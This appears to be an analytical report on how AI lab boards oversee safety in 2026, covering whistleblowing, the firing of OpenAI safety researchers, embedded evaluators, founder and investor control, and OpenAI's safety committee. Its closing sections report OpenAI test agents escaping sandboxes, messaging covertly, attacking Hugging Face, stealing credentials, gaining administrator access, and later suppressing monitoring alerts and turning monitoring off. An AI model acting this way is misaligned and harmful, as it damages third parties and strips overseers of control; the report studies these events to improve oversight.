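Staff can tell directors what is wrong, but they depend on the executives for their jobs. Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company fired him for taking security concerns to the board and used a pretext to do it. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees cannot check, and they may conclude that going to the board would put their jobs at risk.

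Anonymous whistleblower lines are meant to help directors find out what is wrong. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers. The developer must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any officer or director whom the report accuses.

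This gives directors a source of information that managers cannot lawfully keep from them, but it is slow. If a company shares reports only as often as the law requires, a warning could take up to three months to reach the board, while a decision to restart a test may take a day. Anonymity is also hard to preserve in small teams. If four people ran an experiment and a complaint describes it in detail, their manager has a one in four chance of guessing who wrote it.

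### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni, who tested whether models behave as intended, had also helped with that investigation. Jasmine Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe.

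OpenAI first said that the three fired safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The *Journal*'s sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

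The researchers responded on 8 October with a public letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time. They argued that if normal conduct could now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They wanted the committee to treat the firings as a safety matter, because frightened employees would stop raising problems.

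Each also described the reasons they had heard. Korbak said OpenAI told him in a meeting that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express (2026), he believes the real reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Researchers currently monitor this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

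Balesni said he learned in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. In her account, as reported by Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She said she then opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

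Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and the three wrote in their letter that he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives. They also mentioned rumours about "a shared board-level memo" and said that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

OpenAI's "research leaders" replied in a note on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to safety concerns and declined to argue the details in public. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

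No director signed the reply, and the directors do not appear to have responded publicly. They may have looked into the case in private.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. They disagree about whether the conduct broke the rules, whether OpenAI explained itself properly and whether safety advocacy contributed to the dismissals. The retaliation claim is unproven, and OpenAI has not published the evidence outsiders would need to judge its own claim.

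Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, so someone could have broken a rule while doing what managers had encouraged. OpenAI may also have sound legal reasons for keeping personnel matters private. But whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what to avoid, and their safest course is to say less to outsiders and perhaps to directors.

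The committee is better placed than the public to settle the matter because it could hire its own lawyer, read the investigation file and interview the three researchers without publishing private details. If it relied only on the executives' summary, it would be using the same channel that was questioned in the letter.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with continuing access inside a lab, close to an employee's. The evaluator can see raw evidence, and their career doesn't depend on the chief executive. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing evaluators into the labs and committed Anthropic to doing so. On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

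Anthropic announced its first arrangement of this kind on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information such as customer data. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower work and need permission to publish.

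OpenAI had already tried a smaller version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system on site, under escort. They found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has patched. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

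The work of the four assessors that OpenAI signed up in November differs a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

| Assessor and company | Subject | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Publishes without prior approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |
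| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, unpaid; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the four assessors can read Slack, where employees talk to one another. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo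 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with bad news about a manager would therefore have good reason not to contact Apollo.

OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment in early 2027. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is one of the things a board most needs to know.

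Transluce's contract could help directors a great deal because the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, including those it can't publish. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if OpenAI's staff and executives don't resolve them. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so directors could ask why OpenAI refused.

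Someone still has to read the findings, and the committee's members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation employs anyone specifically to help the members oversee the company. The executives could therefore end up summarising a long technical report for the directors.

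## How can investors, founders and staff put pressure on a board?

Directors who receive an accurate warning still have to act on it, and acting may cost other people a lot of money. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). People with a stake in a lab can influence its board without disputing a test result. Some can replace the directors, while others can withhold money, give the directors something they would not want to lose, or threaten to leave.

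### Votes

In most listed companies, each share carries one vote and nobody owns enough shares to decide a board election alone. Founders of technology companies often keep a special class of shares with ten votes each and sell shares with one vote or none to the public, so they can own a small part of the company and still choose its board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count in which 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Stock exchanges call a listed company "controlled" if one holder or group elects most of its directors, and they exempt it from some governance rules.

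At Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data vendor. A director needs a majority of the votes present to win re-election, and one who falls short must offer to resign. If Page and Brin agreed, they could vote down any director who had insisted on halting a DeepMind model. The other directors know this, so Page and Brin would probably never have to do it.

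Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking a legal structure that would give the company more independence from Google, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The leaders had no votes to use against Google, so they could only ask, and Google ended the talks.

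Alphabet's directors have the final say on DeepMind's models, and they also oversee a search engine, YouTube and a cloud business. In October 2025 they set up a Risk and Compliance Committee of three directors, which met once before the end of the year. Shareholders then proposed adding AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. The investor coalition ICCR (2026) complained that Alphabet had removed a reference to human and civil rights from that charter. Alphabet (2026) replied that the whole board was responsible for AI risk and had the technical depth to handle it without "prescriptive mandates". The board may well have that depth, but because its ten members share the responsibility, no particular director has to read a model's test results.

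The AI oversight proposal at Alphabet won 3.73% of the vote. Founder control doesn't fully explain this defeat. Assuming the ten-vote shares all backed the board, the proposal still won only about 11.5% of the remaining votes, by the vendor's estimate. On the same assumption, a proposal to give every share one vote won 31.1% of all votes but about 96% of the remaining votes. Alphabet's outside shareholders seem to want more power over the board, but few of them supported this kind of AI oversight.

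At Meta, which develops the Muse AI models, Mark Zuckerberg held 60.6% of the votes on 1 October 2026 with 13.4% of the shares, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. A dispute that year showed how much pressure his directors could put on him. Meta's managers and directors had concluded in late 2025 that the company needed much more money for AI, and they considered raising it by issuing a new class of non-voting shares. Zuckerberg agreed in principle but did not want the new shares, or his own future sales, to weaken his control. The directors thought it unfair that he could sell his shares and keep absolute power.

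Meta's directors asked Mark Zuckerberg for sunset terms, under which his special shares would become ordinary ones if he died, became disabled, left the company or sold most of his stake. He refused. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained* recounts from Meta's filing that by early September the three directors handling the negotiations had discussed resigning. Zuckerberg had also raised the possibility of leaving California, where Meta has its headquarters, and he told directors over dinner that he would put his Palo Alto house up for sale in four days. The directors moved faster after that. In the final deal he accepted limits on selling his shares and agreed to stay in California for eight years, with some exceptions, but the directors did not get the sunset terms.

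Zuckerberg might yield more easily on the safety of one model than he did in this dispute over shares. The directors also won some concessions. But he had enough votes to approve the new shares himself, and the strongest threat the directors are known to have discussed was resigning.

Elon Musk has even firmer control of SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, xAI. Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company* reports that he held about 85% of the votes before SpaceX listed in June 2026. The company raised about $75 billion at a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, so it sold at most about 5% of itself. The shares it sold carry one vote each, so the sale can only have reduced Musk's share of the votes slightly.

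SpaceX told investors that it would not need a majority of independent directors, or independent committees for pay and nominations. Dastin, Kerber and Wang (2026), in *SpaceX IPO Filing Shows Elon Musk Can Retain Board Control*, found that it only had to have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. SpaceX may still appoint more independent directors, as Meta has done. Nobody except Musk has the votes to remove him from SpaceX. In 2025 he said that he wanted enough control of Tesla, his car company, to steer it, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

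Anthropic is a controlled company too, because its founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, but a separate trust elects four of its seven directors.

### Money with conditions

An investor without a vote can still influence a board through the terms of an investment. In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional for-profit form, according to The Conversation. Conversion would have let investors own ordinary shares, with no cap on their profits. OpenAI's nonprofit board kept the legal right to refuse the change, but refusing would have left the company owing investors billions of dollars while it was trying to raise more.

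OpenAI agreed its new structure with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. SoftBank's condition that OpenAI restructure probably helped bring the change about, but it is hard to say how much, because a company that needed tens of billions of dollars had reason to restructure anyway.

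After the restructuring, the nonprofit held 26% of the for-profit company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The nonprofit still appoints the for-profit's entire board, so The Conversation seems to overstate the change when it describes this as a loss of nearly three-quarters of the nonprofit's control. Investors gained a larger claim on future profits, so they lose more whenever the board holds back a product.

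An investor's funding can also depend on how fast a lab expands. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips. A safety pause that delayed installing new chips could therefore have delayed the money too, even if AMD had no view on the pause.

### Suppliers that own shares

Labs spend much of the money they raise on chips and computing power, and some of their suppliers have become shareholders. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its public offering had raised about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. At the same time, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of non-voting shares. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron $1 billion each, and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC $500 million, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic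 to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026).

Google sells computing power to Anthropic, competes with it through DeepMind, owns more than 13% of it and has promised it money. Google's purchase of Anthropic shares came under a financing contract from March 2026, according to Infobae's *Siete proveedores de Anthropic comprarán USD 26.000 millones de sus acciones* (2026). Before the sale, Anthropic could ask Google for another $20 billion, subject to conditions, and afterwards for $10 billion, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author but links to the prospectus. In effect, Anthropic received in cash $10 billion that Google might have withheld, so Google now has less money it can threaten to withhold.

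Broadcom's $1 billion purchase is small next to its other dealings with Anthropic. Exame's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft e outras gigantes da tecnologia investem US$ 26 bi* (2026) explains that in October a group of banks and investors announced a $63 billion arrangement to buy Broadcom's processors and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom also offers Anthropic financing to help pay the rent. It may therefore earn money from the equipment while also being Anthropic's lender and shareholder. If Anthropic slowed down for safety reasons, Broadcom might lose a little on the shares and much more on future orders.

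The shares these suppliers bought carry no vote on ordinary matters. Their influence comes from contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

A company's commitments to its suppliers can put pressure on its board even if the suppliers say nothing. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that pace, which is slightly less than the payments due. It also made an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months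 of 2026. If the board delayed an important model, the company would lose some revenue and still owe the payments.

For a while the new money makes a delay easier to afford. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the two share sales, $46 billion more than its commitments for the coming year. But Infobae puts the amount due by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. After the first year's $70.7 billion, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, so the whole of the November fundraising would pay for one such year. Unless Anthropic can renegotiate its contracts or resell the capacity, a long pause will be harder for its directors to afford in 2028 than in 2026.

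### What directors stand to lose

Alphabet forbids its directors from hedging their shares in the company (buying protection against a fall in the price). This is good practice if the aim is to make directors think like shareholders, but it is less helpful when a director has to decide whether to delay a profitable model for the sake of people who own no shares.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela Amodei, both sit on the company's board, which she chairs. Lichtenberg reports that the co-founders own about 240 million shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price. All seven have pledged 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, each would lose about $2 billion on paper. The pledge reduces the loss in money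 they meant to keep to about $400 million, but it may also give them a charitable reason to want a high share price.

Some ties do not show up in a director's shareholdings. Dina Powell McCormick moved from Meta's board to its management, as Zuckerberg noted in a letter to shareholders (Meta, 2026). Nothing suggests that this affected her votes, but a director who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever can offer it. Tesla counts a majority of its directors as independent under stock-exchange rules, and its board includes Musk's brother and a former Tesla executive. In 2024 a judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay package because the board had lacked independence when it approved the deal, although a later ruling restored the pay. Some of OpenAI's directors run companies that are OpenAI customers.

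Directors may also feel loyal to whoever chose them. The economists Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen tested this in *Co-opted Boards* (2014) by measuring "co-option", the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Where co-option was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Their pay was also higher without being tied more closely to results, and their companies invested more.

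Researchers counted the independent directors who had joined the board before the chief executive arrived. This count was a better predictor of how well a board monitored its chief executive than the usual count of all independent directors. For example, if five of a board's seven directors are independent but only two of those five joined before the chief executive, the board is 71% independent by the usual measure and 29% by the stricter one.

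The study covered pay, dismissals and investment, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a successful chief executive stays in the job longer, and more new directors join in that time.

Co-option, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took over, needs adjusting for founder-controlled labs. Page and Brin control the votes at Alphabet, and no director was there before them. Yet co-option there looks healthy, at between 10% and 30%, because it is measured from December 2019, when Sundar Pichai became chief executive. One of the ten directors joined in 2022 and two others during 2019. At Meta, Zuckerberg has been chief executive since he founded the company, so co-option is 100%. A founder's board may still include people willing to stand up to him, as Meta's negotiations suggest, but this measure cannot identify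 them.

### Staff

AI companies give employees much of their pay in shares, which often carry no votes. Alphabet gives staff only non-voting shares and recorded about $25 billion in share-based pay for 2025. Meta plans to pay staff in its new non-voting shares too. Employees paid this way gain when the company grows but cannot vote for directors, so they have to influence the board by speaking out or leaving.

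Suppose an Anthropic employee has 10,000 shares. They were worth $971,700 at the end of the first day of trading, when the price was $97.17, and $889,100 a day later, when it was $88.91. The shares lost $82,600 in value in one day without any safety decision. An employee who expects a delayed launch to lower the price by a similar amount would expect to lose about as much from the delay.

Employees have more reason to put pressure on a board when they can't yet sell their shares. Staff at a private company usually have to wait for it to arrange a sale, and a crisis can stop that sale. OpenAI's employees had reason to fear this when they signed their letter in November 2023. Once a company is listed and any restrictions on selling have expired, employees can sell a few shares at a time instead of depending on one deal. Anthropic's listing may therefore make a sudden staff revolt less likely,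 even though employees now see the share price every day.

Staff have also pushed for more caution. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of a more careful pace of development, launched with the signatures of more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. Many of them presumably own shares or hope to receive them, which makes their signatures more persuasive than a similar appeal from outsiders with nothing to lose. However, employees who expect every lab to slow down together may not expect to lose much.

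This letter put much less pressure on any one board than the 2023 letter had. Its signatories worked in an industry with several large employers, and signing did not commit them to leaving. The letter could still help a board that wants to delay a model. If directors know that many of their researchers want more caution, they have less reason to fear that a delay will cause mass resignations.

### Could investors and founders make a board more careful?

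Investors can have a financial reason to favour caution over speed, because they lose from a disaster too. Suppose that releasing a model now, without further tests, would add $5 billion to the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion, while a disaster would reduce the company's value to zero. The release is a bad bet for shareholders if the chance of disaster is above 5 in 1,500, or about 1 in 300. Investors who took such odds seriously would want a board that was willing to wait.

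A founder with most of the votes may find waiting easier still, since missing a quarter's targets could get an ordinary chief executive fired but not a controlling founder. Anthropic warned investors that its structure might lead to decisions that conflicted with their financial interests. According to The Straits Times, it also named products it had held back, such as Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it gave to a limited group, and image and video generators it had chosen not to build. These are the company's own examples, and it decided against the generators partly to save computing power for research. Still, such choices would be harder to defend to shareholders who could remove the board.

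It is also unclear whether shareholders suffer when founders keep control. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that, among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because founders with the best companies are the ones who can insist on keeping control.

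The weak point in this argument is that shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If the disaster in the example did $15 trillion of total damage, society would want to stop the release at a risk above 1 in 3,000. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, shareholders would still go ahead, because they would expect to gain $5 billion and lose $1.5 billion, but the total expected damage would be $15 billion. Large funds that own part of almost every company would bear more of that damage and so have more reason to be careful, but they have few votes in a founder's company. BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder at Alphabet, has 2.5% of the votes.

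Founder control has a similar problem because it protects founders whether or not they want to be careful. Meta has recently provided examples of both.

ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. The delay did not put his job at risk, which fits the theory. But he mentioned it while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful. OpenAI, which has no controlling founder, also dropped a planned release that month after its own tests went badly, so a lab evidently does not need a founder with most of the votes to delay a model.

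In the other example, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the subject at annual meetings, but the company resisted. Here some investors were asking for more care, and Zuckerberg's votes let Meta ignore them. Without those votes the activists might still have lost, as the supporters of AI oversight probably would have at Alphabet.

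The $18 billion settlement is about 1% of Meta's value, which Mint put at $1.7 trillion, and roughly an eighth of what Meta planned to spend on data centres and other equipment in 2026. A company this size can pay that much. The loss hurts investors, but it is too small and came too late to have made them demand a safer product years earlier. An AI disaster large enough to threaten the whole company would give them a much stronger motive, if they believed in the danger beforehand. Even with investors that motivated, Meta's directors could not have forced a delay on Zuckerberg if he had been determined to use his votes against them.

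## Has OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee worked as a check?

Only the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can replace OpenAI's directors. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can make the company halt a release. The committee's chair has testified that it has delayed models, so it is more than a formality. But it did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July 2026, and the public still does not know whether its members had heard of the warning signs.

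Much of the public detail about the committee's powers and the attack comes from a September 2026 report by Not For Private Gain. The coalition considers OpenAI's 2025 restructuring a major loss for the public, so its judgements are a critic's. For most of its factual claims, it cites the agreements, the trial transcript or OpenAI's incident report.

### From giving advice to halting releases

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the heads of preparedness, alignment and security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Six of the ten members, including Altman, worked for the company whose procedures they were assessing. The committee could only make recommendations to the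 full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

After that review, in September 2024, OpenAI turned the committee into an "independent Board oversight committee". Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members and no longer listed Altman, Taylor or any employee. The committee could now delay a release "along with the full board". It had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, which OpenAI released that month, and was to receive regular reports on later models before and after their release.

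This power rested on OpenAI's own decision, so the board could presumably have taken it back. The restructuring of October 2025 put it on a firmer footing. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 commitments, which appear in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). According to Not For Private Gain, the agreements give the committee the following:

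- Review: it oversees the safety and security practices that the company and its affiliates follow when developing and deploying models.
- Mitigation: it can require the company to reduce a risk, up to and including halting a release.
- Approval: it has a contractual right of approval over the company's actions relating to safety and security.
- Access: its chair sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the meetings of the company's board.

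The right of approval could be the strongest of these, because it might let the committee block a dangerous test as well as a launch. But OpenAI has not published the contract or the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, so outsiders can't tell whether restarting a risky test needs the committee's consent. They also don't know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which would show how broadly the company interprets "security".

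The agreements also limit what directors may consider. On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter suspends the usual balancing of interests and requires them to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. If a two-month delay would cost $3 billion in revenue, the directors could not treat the investors' loss as a reason to launch. They could still argue that the lost revenue would leave less money for safety research, or that a less careful rival would take the lead, because both arguments concern the mission. The rule is useful, but a determined director could get around it. It also applies only once someone has decided that an issue concerns safety, and OpenAI has not said how it makes that decision.

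### Nine directors on both boards

Since September 2026 the Foundation has had 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined that month.

If the committee ordered the company to halt a launch and the company refused, the Foundation's last resort would be to remove the company's directors. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on whether to remove themselves. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four of the nine to join them for a majority. The dispute might never reach a vote, because a director who has agreed to a launch date on the company's board may be reluctant to oppose it on the Foundation's.

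The overlap gives the nine directors first-hand knowledge of the company, and a fully separate board might know much less. Both boards must also judge safety decisions by the mission, so a director who followed that rule strictly would reach the same decision on either. The agreements require yearly training on the two sets of duties, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, and OpenAI has not said whether the Foundation has its own lawyer.

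Even a separate Foundation board would care about the company's value. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake was worth about $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation. A safety decision that lowered that valuation by 10% would cost the Foundation about $19 billion it could have spent on charity. None of this money belongs to the directors, but it gives them a respectable reason to worry about the share price.

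### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee acts is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", besides the delays caused by the committee's questions. He also said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority. *Not For Private Gain* found this encouraging and rated OpenAI compliant on the power to halt releases.

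Kolter was under oath, and OpenAI's records could have contradicted him. He also referred to a "final review", which suggests that the committee reviews models before launch, even though OpenAI's safety framework does not require the chief executive to wait for that review.

But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long. Kolter had been chair for about 20 months when he testified, and OpenAI has not said how many models the committee reviewed in that time, so outsiders cannot tell how often it objects. The two requests may also predate October 2025, when the committee gained stronger powers.

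The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays disrupted their plans little. A delay could mean waiting three days for a missing test result or holding back a flagship product for three months. Kolter also said the committee "requested" the delays. If managers agreed both times, the committee has not yet had to force the company to do anything. The delays therefore don't show whether an order would survive the kind of resistance that reversed the board's decision in 2023.

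### The attack on Hugging Face

Kolter's testimony concerned releases. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and the trouble behind it started on the same day that he testified. OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately, each in its own sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the internet. Not For Private Gain reconstructs what happened from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

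- 12 May: agents began leaving one another messages on an improvised board inside OpenAI's systems.
- 27 June: OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
- 4 July: agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and, in rebuilding it, wiped the message board without meaning to. The agents found another way to communicate three days later.
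- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- The following weekend: about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, carrying out more than 17,000 separate actions.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models had done it.

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

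OpenAI had tools that might have caught the problem earlier, but it later acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Leaving them off was a choice about how to run a test, and the agreements let the committee review the company's practices in developing models. The committee could have asked months earlier which tests ran without monitoring, and required the company to monitor the most dangerous ones.

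The coalition Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. The California Attorney General makes the same claim in the lawsuit he filed in November against the Foundation and the company. OpenAI does not appear to have answered the coalition directly, but its spokesperson said the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards.

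The comparison with other labs has some merit, because Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain replies that those incidents came from an outside vendor's mistakes in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's models found new flaws in the company's own sandbox, and many agents worked together. OpenAI also had earlier warnings, and its staff had looked into at least some of them. That makes the decision to restart on 7 July harder to excuse, although the warnings are easier to interpret now than they were in June.

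### What did the committee know, and when?

OpenAI has not said whether it told the committee about the messages in May, the advice of 27 June or the restart. It has said only that the committee is overseeing the investigation into the incident. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a TechCrunch report, noted in September that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety.

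The directors can't have known about the attack as it happened, because OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed it. They probably weren't told about the earlier signs either, because staff did not understand the messages in May, and responders who thought a test could continue had little reason to alert a board committee. If so, the committee had the authority to stop the tests but lacked the information it needed to do so. If managers did tell the committee in June or early July and it let the tests go on, its judgement failed, and better reporting alone would not fix the problem.

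A warning would also have had to reach the committee quickly. The attack came about two weeks after the responders' advice and four days after the restart, so a monthly briefing could easily have come too late to report either. A rule that staff must tell the committee's chair within a day whenever an agent escapes its sandbox would have given the committee time to act, provided that staff recognised the escape.

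It is unclear how much the committee now learns about such events. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The committee may have received the full list, but OpenAI has not said so. The problems also continued after the committee took on the investigation. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press's account of the complaint.

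David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in the autumn, sees a more basic problem than missed reports. He says the company fixes safety problems only once they appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argues that AI labs should learn from fields such as aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in layers of protection before anything fails. If he is right, a committee that reviews each incident afterwards will always be too late to prevent it, so it would have to require evidence that a test is safe before the test begins.

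### The training pauses and the Astra models

OpenAI became more cautious after July. In August it paused some training and testing of Astra, its next major model, because it concluded that the Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It is unclear what part, if any, the committee had in that pause or in the broader halt in September, though both are steps a safety committee might demand. Managers had other reasons to act by then, including the attack and, from September, an investigation by Bonta's office.

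The committee's part in releasing GPT-6 Astra is a little clearer. InternetUA reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. If that is accurate, it either approved the launch in early September or chose not to stop it. It may also have insisted on conditions, such as limits on who could use the model's hacking abilities, but nothing public shows that it did.

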